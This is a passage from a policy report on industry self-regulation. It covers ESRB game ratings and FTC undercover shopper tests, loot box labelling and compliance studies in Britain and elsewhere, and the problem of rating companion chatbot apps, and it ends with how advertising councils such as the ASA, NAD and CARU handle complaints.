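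For *Part 6* of an oral history of the board, Harris (2020) interviewed two of the staff who run the rating process. At least three raters watch the video but do not play the game. When Harris wrote, the board had two full-time raters and about five part-timers, and it kept their names secret even from publishers. Each rater writes down a rating alone, so that nobody just goes along with the others, and writes another after a discussion. Staff compare the result with past ratings of similar games and can overrule the raters, but rarely do. The publisher either accepts the rating or changes the game and starts again.

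Critics objected that publishers choose the footage. According to the FTC's 2007 report, the board replied that a game could last up to a hundred hours and that only expert players could get through it, while it wanted raters who resembled the general public. The board relies on later checks to catch what the footage left out. In 2007, publishers had to send in the packaging and the finished game within 15 days of release, and testers now usually play a retail game for four or five hours.

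The board can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding content. It can also make a company pull advertisements or, as the Entertainment Software Association notes, re-manufacture a product to correct its label. In the year to June 2006 the board issued more than 100 citations, over 80 percent of them for technical faults.

A publisher that didn't get its games rated would have almost nowhere to sell a boxed game. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo do not license unrated games for their consoles, and the large chains do not stock them. Changing the company's name wouldn't help, because its next game would need a rating too. Getting a rating is also cheap. A fan-run wiki, Retro CDN's *Entertainment Software Rating Board*, lists the fee as $800 for a game that cost less than $250,000 to develop and $4,000 for any other. By early 2003 about 350 publishers had submitted more than 8,000 titles. The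 board's staff will help a one-person studio fill in the form.

Most large retailers refuse to sell games rated Adults Only (AO), so publishers cut scenes to get a Mature (M) rating instead. Some consumer groups suspected that the raters felt the same pressure and gave an M to games that deserved an AO.

The board did less well where no gatekeeper helped. Its code bars advertisements for M-rated games from websites where at least 45 percent of the audience is under 17. The FTC looked at 20 M-rated games from 2006 and found advertisements for 16 of them on such sites.

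A boxed game changes little after it ships, so one rating can serve for years, as it could not for a companion chatbot.

### What the undercover shoppers found

In June 1999, six weeks after the Columbine school shootings, President Bill Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children. The FTC ran its first undercover test for the resulting report, FTC (2000). A contractor recruited children aged 13 to 16 around the country. A parent drove each child to a shop or cinema but stayed out of the transaction. The child tried to buy an M-rated game, a music CD with a warning about explicit content, or a ticket to an R-rated film, which under-17s may see only with an adult. Families sent in receipts as proof.

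| Children able to buy (percent) | M-rated game | R-rated film ticket | Explicit CD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 83 |
| 2005–06 | 42 | 39 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 47 |

Game sellers' compliance rate therefore rose from 15 percent to 87 percent. They started level with music shops and well behind cinemas, and ended ahead of both.

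The 2005 test is the most useful one for judging small firms. Between October 2005 and January 2006, the FTC sent children to 406 shops in 43 states, 306 of them national retailers' and 100 local or regional. Children could buy the game in 35 percent of attempts at the national chains and 63 percent at the local and regional shops. With samples of that size, the 28-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. A smaller round in the summer of 2006 found the same overall sales rate, 42 percent. Across both rounds, the local and regional shops sold the game in 81 of 131 attempts, or 62 percent, not far below the 69 percent for all shops in 2003.

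The FTC did not repeat that comparison. Until 2006 it sent children to the nearest shop. The FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) explains that from 2008 it divided the visits among the leading chains, roughly by market share. All 253 game visits in 2008, all 250 in 2009 and all 278 in the winter of 2010–11 went to named chains. For 2012 the FTC described its sample as "national and regional chain stores". The 87 percent compliance rate therefore does not measure compliance at independent shops. In the last measurement that included them, independent shops refused about 38 percent of children.

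| Children able to buy an M-rated game (percent) | 2005–06 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameStop and EB Games | 38 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Walmart | 15 | 18 | 21 | 20 |
| Best Buy | 33 | 20 | 26 | 16 |
| Target | 37 | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| Toys R Us | 37 | 27 | 44 | 10 |
| Kmart | 49 | 31 | 28 | 10 |
| Local and regional sellers | 62 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The new sampling method exaggerated the improvement in 2008, but most of it was real. The six chains in the table and Circuit City appear in both the 2005–06 and the 2008 results. If each had behaved in 2008 as it had before, children would have succeeded in about 34 percent of that year's visits to them, but they succeeded in only 19 percent. Better conduct therefore accounts for roughly 15 points of the 22-point drop in the headline figure, and the change in sampling accounts for most of the rest. Walmart, which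 had been far ahead in 2005–06, stayed at the same level.

### Why the chains changed

Shops faced no federal penalty for selling an M-rated game to a child. But state and federal lawmakers who complained of weak enforcement in shops were pushing for bans on selling violent games to minors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survey*, a Reuters report on the 2005 test. In its 2013 article *FTC Survey*, the shops' trade association, the Entertainment Merchants Association (EMA), called effective enforcement "our best argument against government regulation".

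The threat of a law can't explain the timing by itself. It had existed in some form since 1993, yet in 2000 shops still sold to 85 percent of the children who tried. Enforcement also continued after the most direct version of the threat ended. In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors, citing the FTC's 2009 report among other sources. The following spring, children could still buy M-rated games in only 13 percent of attempts. A year is a short time, and shops may have expected new bills, but companies can keep using habits and software after the fear that led them to adopt them has passed.

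Published test results added to the pressure on shops. The EMA recalled the first FTC result as an unpleasant surprise and a "wake-up call", but in December 2001 the FTC reported that retailers had made few changes. On 14 October 2003 the agency released the 69 percent figure in *Results of Nationwide Undercover Survey Released* (2003), and on 29 October it held a public workshop on industry self-regulation. That December major retailers promised to have a programme for limiting sales to under-17s in place by the end of 2004. In the next test, the rate of sales was 27 points lower.

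Music shops faced the same tests and bad publicity, but their figure fell only from 83 to 76 percent in those years. Publishing a compliance rate seems to have worked best when it could show that companies had broken a promise.

Naming individual companies may have helped too. In 2009 the FTC named Toys R Us as the one retailer lagging far behind on games. At the next test it sold to 10 percent of the children who tried to buy them, down from 44 percent. Those figures come from only 18 and 31 attempts, and the worst chain in one year tends to look better in the next anyway. But Target appeared in the results for R-rated DVDs year after year and was still selling them to 51 percent of children in 2012.

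The board also began to audit shops. In November 2005 it set up the ESRB Retail Council, whose members included most of the major game sellers. They agreed to refuse M-rated games to children and to help pay for undercover visits to their own shops twice a year. The first audit, in September 2006, found that members turned away 65 percent of children. By November 2007 the figure was 76 percent, according to the games site Kotaku, which reported that the board used the same surveyors as the FTC. In November 2008 it was 80 percent. The FTC's own test found the same rate the next spring, which makes the board's figures easier to believe.

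The audits started too late to explain the drop from 69 to 42 percent. They may well have contributed to the later fall, but the chains were changing their tills in the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate. By 2009, seven of the eight major retailers that the FTC questioned had tills that prompted cashiers to ask for photo identification when they scanned an M-rated game. Cashiers asked children their age in 24 percent of visits in 2003 and 80 percent in 2009.

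A till prompt suits a large chain because head office can change what happens in every branch with one software update. The market was also concentrated. Of the 250 visits that the FTC allotted largely by market share in 2009, 129 went to GameStop and Walmart, so two companies' decisions could determine much of the result. Independent shops had more reason to free ride, and the 63 percent figure for local and regional sellers is consistent with that, though those shops may simply have lacked the software or never heard of the promise.

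Being large did not by itself make a chain strict, however, because the same chains sold other products to children much more often. In 2008 Best Buy refused 80 percent of the children who tried to buy an M-rated game, but only 47 percent of those who tried to buy an explicit CD and 17 percent of those who tried to buy the unrated DVD version of an R-rated film (FTC 2008). In 2012 Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to half of those who tried to buy one. In 2006 national sellers sold cinema tickets to 38 percent of children and smaller sellers to 41 percent, and for R-rated DVDs the figures were 71 and 73 percent. The gap between large and small sellers was wide only for games, where only the large companies had made a promise.

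The rules for music and games also differed. Unlike an M rating, the warning label on a CD doesn't state an age, and the record company or artist decides whether to apply it. The music industry maintains that the label doesn't mean a recording is unsuitable for any particular age. In 2009, only two of seven major music retailers had a policy against selling labelled CDs to under-17s. Neither backed it with prompts or audits, and children bought the CDs just as easily at those two retailers as elsewhere.

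Cinemas had a clear age rule and, after the 2000 report, a twelve-point plan from their trade association, with compliance officers to carry it out. The share of children they sold tickets to fell slowly, from 46 percent to 24 percent. The FTC found that in the winter of 2010–11 the smaller circuits, which it grouped together as "other", sold tickets to 49 percent of the children, compared with about 28 percent at the eight named chains.

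A combination of these explanations is the most convincing. The threat of a law gave a few large companies a reason to promise to enforce ratings, and the FTC's tests showed whether they did. Till prompts and audits then made enforcement routine. We can't rank these causes precisely, because no shops faced one without the others. In a market of small firms, the promise is the part most likely to fail, since the shops that never made one went on selling.

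### What the tests did not measure

The FTC's shoppers tested whether a child could buy a game rated M. They did not check whether the game deserved that rating, or whether games rated E or T (for teenagers) deserved a stricter one, so a shop could pass the test even if the ratings it enforced were wrong.

Evidence on the ratings' accuracy is mixed. Kimberly Thompson of the Harvard School of Public Health played portions of games and reported that 44 percent of E-rated games had no descriptor for violence although violent acts took up more than a third of the game. The board replied that descriptors flag what parents would most want to know about and are not a complete list. In a study for the board, parents agreed with its ratings 82 percent of the time, found them too lenient 13 percent of the time and too strict 5 percent of the time. Parents' agreement is a reasonable test of a label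 meant for parents, but it doesn't account for scenes they didn't see.

Children can also still play games that shops refuse to sell them. In 2005 the National Institute on Media and the Family, a campaign group, surveyed more than 600 pupils aged roughly 9 to 18, and seven in ten said they played M-rated games. Some of them were old enough to buy the games, and others may have got them from parents or friends.

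The tests covered only physical shops. In 2009 the FTC checked six large retailers' websites and found that all six let a customer buy an M-rated game with a gift card, which a child could buy with cash. Three asked the customer to confirm their age but had no way of checking the answer. The six included GameStop and Target, which refused about nine in ten children at the counter.

A copy of the ESRB site shows that the board was still quoting the 87 percent figure in 2026, fourteen years after the test that produced it. By then much of the market had moved to downloads, where no cashier could ask for identification. In November 2009 the board's database held 75 rated mobile phone games, while Apple's store alone offered thousands. A review process that relied on three raters and a video could not keep up with that many games, and for digital games the board turned to ratings generated from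 developers' own answers to a questionnaire.

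## What happens when developers rate their own apps?

For downloads, the rating boards turned to self-classification. A developer answers a questionnaire about an app, software converts the answers into an age rating, and any checking comes afterwards. The best-known system is the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), whose members include the ESRB, its European counterpart PEGI (Pan-European Game Information) and Germany's USK. Google Play and several other large stores use IARC, while Apple has its own rating system.

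### From questionnaire to rating

Xiao (2023) explains in *Beneath the label* that a developer fills in one form about the app's content, such as violence, sex, drugs and gambling. The software then applies each rating board's criteria to the same answers and produces a different rating for each region, which the national stores display. The war game *Guns of Glory*, for example, was rated "Everyone 10+" in the American version of Google Play and for ages 7 and up in the Danish one.

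The rating comes with short content descriptors, which also vary by region. It may also include "interactive elements", which are notices about what the software lets people do, such as spend money inside a game. These notices are the same in every region.

An app's rating can appear before anyone at a rating board has seen the app. The boards monitor ratings after release, and stores are supposed to make any corrections promptly. Google warns developers that misleading answers can lead to an app's removal from the store. IARC also recognises that changes to an app after release may call for a new rating.

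Human review is far slower than a developer questionnaire. The ESRB listed 698 newly rated games in the year to September 2022, counting some titles more than once. At that pace, rating the roughly 4,040 companion apps that Deepsee.io found in 2026 would take the board almost six years, and those are a small part of the app market. A questionnaire takes none of a rater's time, so it works for any number of apps, but the boards then depend on developers to answer truthfully and on somebody to notice when they don't.

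### Testing the system with loot boxes

A loot box is a video game item with random contents. It may look like a chest, a pack of cards or a prize wheel, and the player pays before finding out what is inside. Some games sell loot boxes for money, while others sell a game currency, such as gems, that players spend on the boxes. Critics compare loot boxes to gambling and worry most about children.

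Loot boxes are a good test of self-classification because anyone who downloads a game can see whether it sells random items, whereas people can disagree about how violent it is.

In April 2020 the ESRB and PEGI announced a label for games that sell loot boxes, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)", and IARC adopted it as an interactive element. The label did not affect the age rating, so a game with loot boxes could still be rated suitable for three-year-olds.

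Xiao looked up the Google Play pages of popular games that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes. When a page had no loot box label, he played the game to confirm that it still sold loot boxes. Of all the games that did, labelled or not, 71.0 percent had no label.

Xiao's 71 percent figure counts exempt games as non-compliant, so it does not mean that 71 percent of developers lied. IARC required the label on Google Play only for games submitted for rating after February 2022, and most of the top earners were older than that. Counting them makes sense from the point of view of a parent, who sees no warning in either case, but it combines games the rule did not cover with games that broke it.

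Xiao also compared the labels that the ESRB and PEGI gave to the same games. Under the fairer of his two methods, 16.1 percent of the games labelled by one board had no label from the other. Most mismatches arose because the ESRB refused to label older games. He found only five cases where a board had plainly missed a loot box, and concluded that buyers could generally trust the labels on new releases. The boards' own reviewers were therefore fairly accurate on the games they handled, but the rules left most of the mobile market unlabelled.

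In a follow-up, *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (2023), Xiao checked the stores run by Epic, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft and found many unlabelled games there too. Some later gained a label, but only after researchers pointed them out and asked for a correction.

### Britain leaves loot boxes to the industry

The British government decided in July 2022 not to legislate on loot boxes. It had found an association between loot boxes and gambling-related harm but could not establish that loot boxes caused the harm, and it concluded that they did not count as gambling under existing law. Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, wrote that legislating before trying industry-led measures would be "premature", according to PC Gamer's *UK Government's loot box inquiry says no changes to law*. The government added that it would "not hesitate to consider legislative options"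 if protections did not improve.

The trade body Ukie (UK Interactive Entertainment) published 11 principles on 18 July 2023 and gave companies a year to adopt them. The principles require games to stop under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent or knowledge, tell players about loot boxes before they download the game, and disclose the odds of each reward. Others cover refunds, parental controls and support for research. Ukie told mobilegamer.biz, which later published *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*, that companies ignoring the principles could face "severe fines" and delisting. The government welcomed independent research into whether companies were complying.

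Xiao and Lund (2025), in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, tested the three principles an outsider can check. They took the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain on 18 January 2024 and again on 18 July 2024, the day the grace period ended. A researcher played each game for an hour, gave an age of 17 whenever asked, and tried to buy a loot box. After the July round they also made real purchases, in case a game intervened only when the player spent the currency.

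Before collecting the results, the researchers set 80 percent as the lowest compliance rate they would call adequate. They invited Ukie and the culture department to name their own thresholds in advance, and both declined.

| Games with loot boxes that complied | January 2024 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a parent's consent before an under-18 could buy | 0 of 74 | 0 of 70 |
| Disclosed loot boxes on the store page | 8 of 83 (9.6%) | 19 of 81 (23.5%) |
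| Gave the odds for at least one loot box | 49 of 83 (59.0%) | 51 of 81 (63.0%) |
| Gave the odds for every loot box found | 11 of 83 (13.3%) | 7 of 81 (8.6%) |

The consent rule had not taken effect in January, so only the July figure shows noncompliance. The denominators in that row are smaller because some games did not let self-declared 17-year-olds play. Counting those games as compliant raises the July rate to 12.5 percent. But all of their age checks relied on the player's word, and most were easy to get around.

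The odds figures depend heavily on how strictly the principle is read. Many games gave odds for their main loot box but not for minor random purchases. Ukie's definition covered both, and was broad enough to include a *Minecraft* world in which defeated enemies drop random items. A company could reasonably have thought that some of these purchases fell outside the rule. Companies had no similar excuse for their store pages. Xiao and Lund accepted any mention of loot boxes anywhere in the description, however obscure, and still only 19 games passed. In all 19, readers had to tap "more" to see the mention.

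The researchers also tested enforcement. On 25 June 2024 they sent Ukie and the department a list of the January games that broke the disclosure rules, with screenshots. The department later told Xiao that it understood Ukie had contacted the app stores. All 81 games on the list were still on sale after 18 July. Of these, 72 had failed to disclose loot boxes and still sold loot boxes. Eleven of the 72 had added a disclosure, at least some because of complaints to regulators in other countries. None of the 70 games with missing odds had added all the missing odds.

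Companies that helped draft the principles were among those that broke them. Activision Blizzard King did not disclose loot boxes on the store page for *Call of Duty: Mobile*, and Electronic Arts left out some of the odds in *Golf Clash*.

Despite its warnings, Ukie had no power to fine or delist anyone. Stores can delist games under their contracts with developers, but Ukie is not a party to those contracts. Apple could have removed games that hid their odds, since its own rules already required disclosure. Stores and rating boards could have acted on missing labels, but they exempted older games. The consent rule existed only in Ukie's document, so nobody could punish a company for breaking it.

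Adding a line to a store description takes a few minutes, so complying cost companies almost nothing apart from any sales lost because of the warning. Most still did not comply, as one would expect if they saw almost no chance of a sanction. Small size can't explain this, because these were the highest-earning mobile games in the country. Xiao and Lund expect compliance to be worse among obscure games.

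Outside attention did seem to help. In July, 19 of the 68 games that had appeared in earlier studies disclosed their loot boxes, while none of the 13 that researchers were examining for the first time did. Thirteen is a small sample, but a difference this large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The compliance rates in the table may therefore be higher than they would have been without that attention.

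### Ukie's objections and the government's own study

Ukie rejected the findings. It told mobilegamer.biz that the study covered a narrow sample and a single platform that does not use the industry's standard ratings, ignored platform-level parental controls, and had not been peer reviewed. It also said that it was "not a regulator" and had no formal enforcement powers.

The complaint about peer review is wrong. The study appeared in *Royal Society Open Science*, and reviewers had accepted its method in March 2024, before the principles took effect. The objection to studying only one platform is partly right, because a study of Apple's store can't show how well IARC's label works elsewhere. But Ukie's principles applied to iPhone games too, and the top-earning games on Apple's and Google's stores are largely the same.

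The disagreement about parental controls is more serious. Apple's Ask to Buy feature sends a parent a request whenever a child tries to buy something. If that satisfies the consent principle, the compliance rate is above zero, but nobody knows by how much because it depends on how many parents switch the feature on. Xiao and Lund excluded it because a parent would typically approve a purchase of gems and hear nothing when the child spent them on loot boxes. The feature also predates the principles, so counting it would mean that the industry had promised nothing new. One publisher, Bandai Namco, told players of a *Dragon Ball Z* game not to use it because the game didn't support it. Xiao and Lund have the stronger argument, but their zero measures what the games themselves did, and some children will have had a parent's approval.

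Ukie put its hopes in a separate evaluation that the government had commissioned in 2024 from the research firm PUBLIC, working with the University of York. The government published it on 4 December 2026. According to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026), researchers played 20 popular mobile and PC games for two hours each and found paid loot boxes in 13 of them. Eight of the 13 were mobile games, and only two of those gave odds for every loot box the researchers found. Apple's store flagged random purchases for four of the eight, and Google Play for six. Eight games are too few for a reliable compliance rate, but the results are consistent with those of Xiao and Lund. The two studies are not fully independent, since Xiao also advised on the government's evaluation.

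The evaluation included a survey of 2,493 children aged 11 to 17, reached through schools. The culture department (DCMS) reported in *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) that 45 percent of children had spent money on loot boxes. The true share may well be lower, because the survey question also covered game currency, which can buy other things, and the schools were a convenience sample. In a separate survey, about a third of parents had never heard of loot boxes or the currency used to buy them.

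The department concluded that the existing protections had "not been fully effective" and announced a four-point plan, which Ukie agreed to lead. The plan calls for better age checks, more awareness of the risks, clearer information, and monitoring and reporting duties. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Loot Box Plan* that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that the government will consider legislation if progress lags. The announcement does not mention penalties.

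### Others step in

While the evaluation was under way, two other bodies put pressure on game companies. One was the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's self-regulator. Its rules treat a store page as an advertisement and the presence of loot boxes as information a buyer needs. CMS's *ASA upholds complaints against Hutch Games over loot boxes and prize odds* reports that in November 2025 the ASA upheld a complaint about the store page for the racing game *F1 Clash*. The game did mention loot boxes, but not clearly enough. It had been one of only two games in Xiao and Lund's January sample to pass their lenient test of both disclosure rules, but it still fell short of the advertising standard.

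Early in 2026 the ASA extended that reasoning to all publishers on Apple's and Google's stores. Its *Enforcement Notice* instructs them to place a statement such as "Contains loot boxes" where readers will see it without expanding the description. A store's standard "Offers In-App Purchases" label is not enough. Publishers had until 26 May 2026 to comply, when the ASA was to begin monitoring, followed by targeted enforcement.

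Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights June 2026* (2026) confirms that the monitoring started and predicts more rulings. The ASA does not seem to have published a compliance rate from the monitoring yet, so it is too early to say whether the notice worked. The notice's reach may also be limited. In 2025 Xiao and Lund wrote that the ASA could not act on the store pages of companies based abroad, which make many of the most popular games.

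Since June 2026 PEGI, the other body, has rated newly submitted games 16 if they sell random items, instead of only labelling them. In October the organisation that runs PEGI ratings in Britain began to re-rate digital games already on sale, including those rated through IARC. *EA Sports FC* and *Pokémon Go* both moved up to 16, according to VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026).

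This closes the gap behind much of Xiao's 71 percent, because it covers old games too. It also means the boards can tighten a questionnaire-based system retroactively without reviewing every game again. The effect of a higher rating on children is less certain, because it depends on whether the store or the phone stops a 12-year-old from downloading a game rated 16.

### Does a law work better?

The best comparison comes from an earlier study by Xiao and colleagues, which he summarises in *Beneath the label*. Chinese law requires games to disclose loot box odds, while in Britain in 2021 only Apple's store rules did. Among the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in each country, 95.6 percent of those with loot boxes disclosed odds in mainland China, compared with 64 percent in Britain. These figures count any game that disclosed odds for at least one loot box. By the same loose measure, the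 British figure was still 63 percent in July 2024, after Ukie's principles had come into force.

The two groups of games were similar and came from the same company's store, so the 32-point gap is good evidence that a legal duty helped. It isn't proof, because China also requires government approval before a game can go on sale, which gives publishers more reason to stay on good terms with the authorities. Publishers of many Chinese games complied grudgingly, placing the odds where few players would look.

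South Korea had also relied on self-regulation but replaced it with a disclosure law. Electronic Arts listed some of the odds in its British football app as "<1%", which Ukie's principles allow. The Korean law required the company to publish figures as precise as 0.045 percent.

Belgium is the main counterexample. In 2018 its gambling regulator declared that paid loot boxes were illegal gambling under existing law, which amounted to a ban. In mid-2022, 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still sold them. Xiao and Lund blame the regulator's limited resources. It had the staff to supervise casinos and betting companies, but the game industry has many more firms, often small and based abroad.

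Some companies did obey the law. Theriault (2026) notes in *Some Pokemon And Nintendo Mobile Games Have Age Rating Raised In Europe* that Nintendo removed *Fire Emblem Heroes* from the Belgian store and that *Pokémon Masters EX* never launched there. Others changed their games only after Xiao's findings reached the press, four years late. Until then, companies that followed the law lost Belgian customers to the many that didn't, much as Character.AI lost teenagers to smaller rivals.

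Since September 2024, Australia's classification law has required a higher age rating for new or updated games with loot boxes. A year later, researchers examined the 100 top-grossing games on each of the two main app stores. Pearls and Irritations' *Loot boxes are still rife in kids’ mobile games* reports that 20 percent on Apple's store and 48 percent on Google Play had a lower rating than the law required. Those percentages are of all the games examined, including ones with no loot boxes, so the failure rate among games subject to the rule must be higher. Google Play, which uses IARC's questionnaire, did much worse than Apple's store, but the study doesn't establish whether the questionnaire was the reason.

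According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2026 to ban the sale of loot boxes to under-18s, but the European Parliament and member states have yet to agree. Judging by Belgium, the ban's effect will depend on who checks the games and how many they can check in a year. A law gives an authority the power to punish, which Ukie lacked, but the authority still needs inspectors.

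### Rating a chatbot

To get a companion chatbot rated on Google Play, its developer fills in a questionnaire designed for games and ordinary apps. Most companion apps receive an adult rating, including 24 of the 30 that Brigham and colleagues tested. This rating is convenient for developers because a rating board has no higher category to move the app into. It is also weakly enforced, much like the M rating on boxed games before shops began enforcing it.

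A lower rating needs to be accurate, and self-classification poses a problem for chatbots that it did not pose for loot boxes. A game developer knows what is in the game, but a chatbot developer has to describe in advance the conversations that another company's model will generate in response to whatever the user types.

Rating boards have faced unpredictable content before, in games where players talk to each other online. The ESRB left online interactions out of its ratings and printed a notice saying so. That was sensible for a racing game with a chat window, but in a companion chatbot the conversation is the product, so a rating that excluded it would cover little more than the artwork and menus.

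Testing a conversational AI app before release helps less than testing a game. Suppose one conversation in a thousand produces sexual content that the app's rating does not allow. A tester who holds 50 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it, and would need roughly 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. An app with 100,000 conversations a day would produce about a hundred of these daily. Short test sessions may also miss the worst behaviour, as with Grok's "Kids mode", which failed after prolonged use.

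Any rating also goes out of date quickly, because the developer can change the characters or the model at any time. Even on the same day, two users of one app may be talking to characters with quite different instructions. IARC allows for changes after release, but somebody first has to notice them. If the girlfriend app on Google Play with a QR-code scanner's identifier began as a scanner, the developer's original answers to the questionnaire would have been true at the time.

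PEGI's new treatment of loot boxes suggests a more workable approach, which is to rate what a product is built to do. A rating could cover whether an app has a lasting character, remembers past conversations, allows sexual role-play or messages users who have gone quiet. These features do not vary from one reply to the next, so a developer can report them accurately and an outsider can check most of them within a few days. A board could then set a minimum age for certain features, as PEGI now does for random items.

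That would still leave out norms that depend on what the chatbot writes, such as how it responds to talk of suicide. To check those, a board would have to repeatedly open accounts and talk to the characters, as the FTC repeatedly sent children into shops. The FTC got useful results from a few hundred visits because a handful of chains sold most of the games. There are several thousand companion apps, most of them tiny, so a board could test the most popular ones regularly but the rest only by random sample.

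## Do advertising councils reach small advertisers?

Advertising has the same difficulty as the app stores because anyone with a bank card can buy an online ad, so there are many sellers, most of them obscure. The industry's response is to fund advertising councils, which write codes for ads and rule on complaints. Britain's is the ASA, which ruled on the loot boxes in *F1 Clash*. In the United States, the non-profit BBB National Programs runs two. Its National Advertising Division (NAD) judges whether ads are truthful, and its Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) deals with advertising and data collection that affect children under 13.

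Ukie's loot box principles could not be enforced against anyone, but an advertising council can act against a company that never joined it by asking whoever carries the ad to take it down. Since 2024 the ASA has dealt with ads for at least six companion chatbots, and these cases are direct evidence of how such firms respond.

### From complaint to ruling in Britain

The British advertising industry set up its self-regulatory system in 1961. The Committee of Advertising Practice, whose members include the industry's trade bodies, writes the code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether an ad has broken it. Most of the money comes from a voluntary levy. When an advertiser books space through a media agency, the agency adds 0.1 percent to the bill, or £1 on a £1,000 poster campaign, and passes it to a separate collecting body. The ASA never learns who has paid, so it can't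 favour them. The ASA's *Our funding* says that advertisers who don't pay "cannot choose to ignore" the code.

A chatbot firm that buys its own ads from TikTok or Meta has no agency to add the levy that funds the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). According to the ASA's *2025 Financial Report*, the levy supplied £11.1 million of its £12.6 million income, while online ads now make up about three-quarters of British advertising spending. An industry taskforce is looking for a new funding model, and the ASA's *UK advertising leaders set up funding taskforce* names Google and Meta as sources of extra money in the meantime. Small firms can therefore avoid contributing to the ASA's costs, though they must still follow its rules.

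On 13 May 2026, someone saw a Facebook ad for Candy AI, an app for designing an "AI girlfriend", and complained that the ad objectified women. In the video, a woman invited viewers to "text her, call her, control her. She will do anything for you", and menus offered a choice of ethnicity, age, hair and personality.

The ASA put the complaint to the advertiser, EverAI, which defended the ad. EverAI argued that "control her" referred to customising a fictional character through on-screen menus, that the ad contained no sexualised images, and that the company marketed the same product to people of every sexual orientation. But it also told the ASA that it had removed the ad and would change the phrase to "control your experiences", or something similar.

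The ASA upheld the complaint. It reasoned that viewers would think of controlling a girlfriend's behaviour because "She will do anything for you" came straight after "control her". It concluded that the ad presented submissiveness as attractive in a woman, and told EverAI not to run it again in that form. UKTN's *UK regulator bans 'offensive' and 'objectifying' AI advert* (2026) covered the ruling in August, about three months after the complainant saw the ad.

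The complaint cost the complainant nothing. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* puts the council's average cost for a formal investigation that year at £1,227. EverAI lost an ad that it could replace the same day, and it paid no fine because the ASA cannot impose one.

### In America, rivals complain

The National Advertising Division (NAD) mostly settles disputes between competitors. BBB National Programs, which runs it, lets any company or non-governmental organisation challenge a national ad. Its *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 143 closed cases. Competitors brought 106, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. NAD's staff opened the other 34 after monitoring the market.

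Challengers pay a filing fee that depends on their revenue. Kelley Drye's *NAD Announces Increases to Filing Fees for 2025* (2024) lists $8,000 for a standard case if the challenger's revenue is under $250 million, and $38,400 if it is over $5 billion. The highest fee for a complex case is $63,200. A faster procedure for single-issue disputes starts at $12,000 for the smaller companies, or $11,200 if the only issue is a disclosure. This procedure allows one round of written argument and takes 20 business days, according to BBB National Programs' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

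Even the lowest fee equals about six and a half years of revenue for Noé Campo's Seewa AI. It is also more than a quarter of what the average companion app outside the top tenth earned in the first half of 2025. Small chatbot firms are therefore unlikely to challenge one another, and a large firm has little reason to spend $38,400 on a rival with 400 users. Cases against small firms would probably have to come from advocacy groups or NAD's own monitoring. NAD gives weight to whether an ad targets vulnerable people, but the AI cases it opened in 2025 concerned productivity tools, phones, home appliances and baby monitors.

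NAD cannot compel an advertiser to take part or to follow its decisions, but if one refuses, it can refer the case to the government, usually to the FTC. Its annual case table marks 12 of the 143 cases "RTG", which almost certainly means "referred to government". Eight of these were among the 119 new cases (7 percent), and four were among the 24 compliance cases (17 percent), in which NAD checks whether an advertiser has followed an earlier decision.

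Neither number is a compliance rate for everyone NAD has ruled on. About 86 cases in 2025 ended with the advertiser having to change or drop at least some claims, but NAD reopened only 24 cases and did not choose them at random. Compliance cases rose from 17 percent of NAD's cases in 2025 to about 20 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a lawyer in the podcast transcript *NAD Trips and Tricks 2026* (BakerHostetler, 2026).

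The case table does not show whether, after a referral, the FTC investigated, sent the advertiser back to NAD or did nothing, so the strength of the legal backstop is hard to judge from NAD's record. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has written that "Industry self-regulation is better for everyone than government regulation," but his support does not show how many referrals the agency pursues.

CARU can open a case without a challenger. Its staff began an inquiry into Buddy AI, an app in which a talking robot teaches languages to children under 12, while monitoring the market. The app resembles a companion chatbot because the robot is a lasting character that generates its replies. According to BBB National Programs' *Following Children's Advertising Review Unit Inquiry, Buddy AI Comes into Compliance* (2025), CARU concluded that the company had not clearly explained what personal information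 it collected from children, made reasonable efforts to notify parents directly, linked prominently to its privacy notice or obtained verifiable parental consent. The company changed the app during the inquiry, and CARU closed the case in February 2025. BBB National Programs reported that KidGeni, another AI service for children, promised to comply after a similar case.

Here a council changed how a conversational product handled its users' data, which is more than the ASA has done. But CARU was applying a federal children's privacy law as well as its own guidelines, so Buddy AI's owner also had to consider possible action by the FTC. CARU also runs a privacy programme that the FTC has approved under that law. Buddy AI was not obscure either, with 20 million downloads in the previous year. Companion chatbots mostly carry adult ratings, and the users legislators worry about are often teenagers,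 but CARU is concerned only with under-13s, according to BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU)*.

### Scanning sixty million ads

In 2012 the ASA spent 5 percent of its regulatory resources on looking for problems itself and 67 percent on complaints. By the end of 2025 it spent 45 percent on looking for problems and 38 percent on complaints, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Software has helped make this possible. The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system collects ads from social media, search engines and websites. AI models then pick out ads on a chosen topic, such as cosmetic surgery, and flag any that may break a rule. Staff review the flagged ads and decide what to do, and what they learn goes back into the system.

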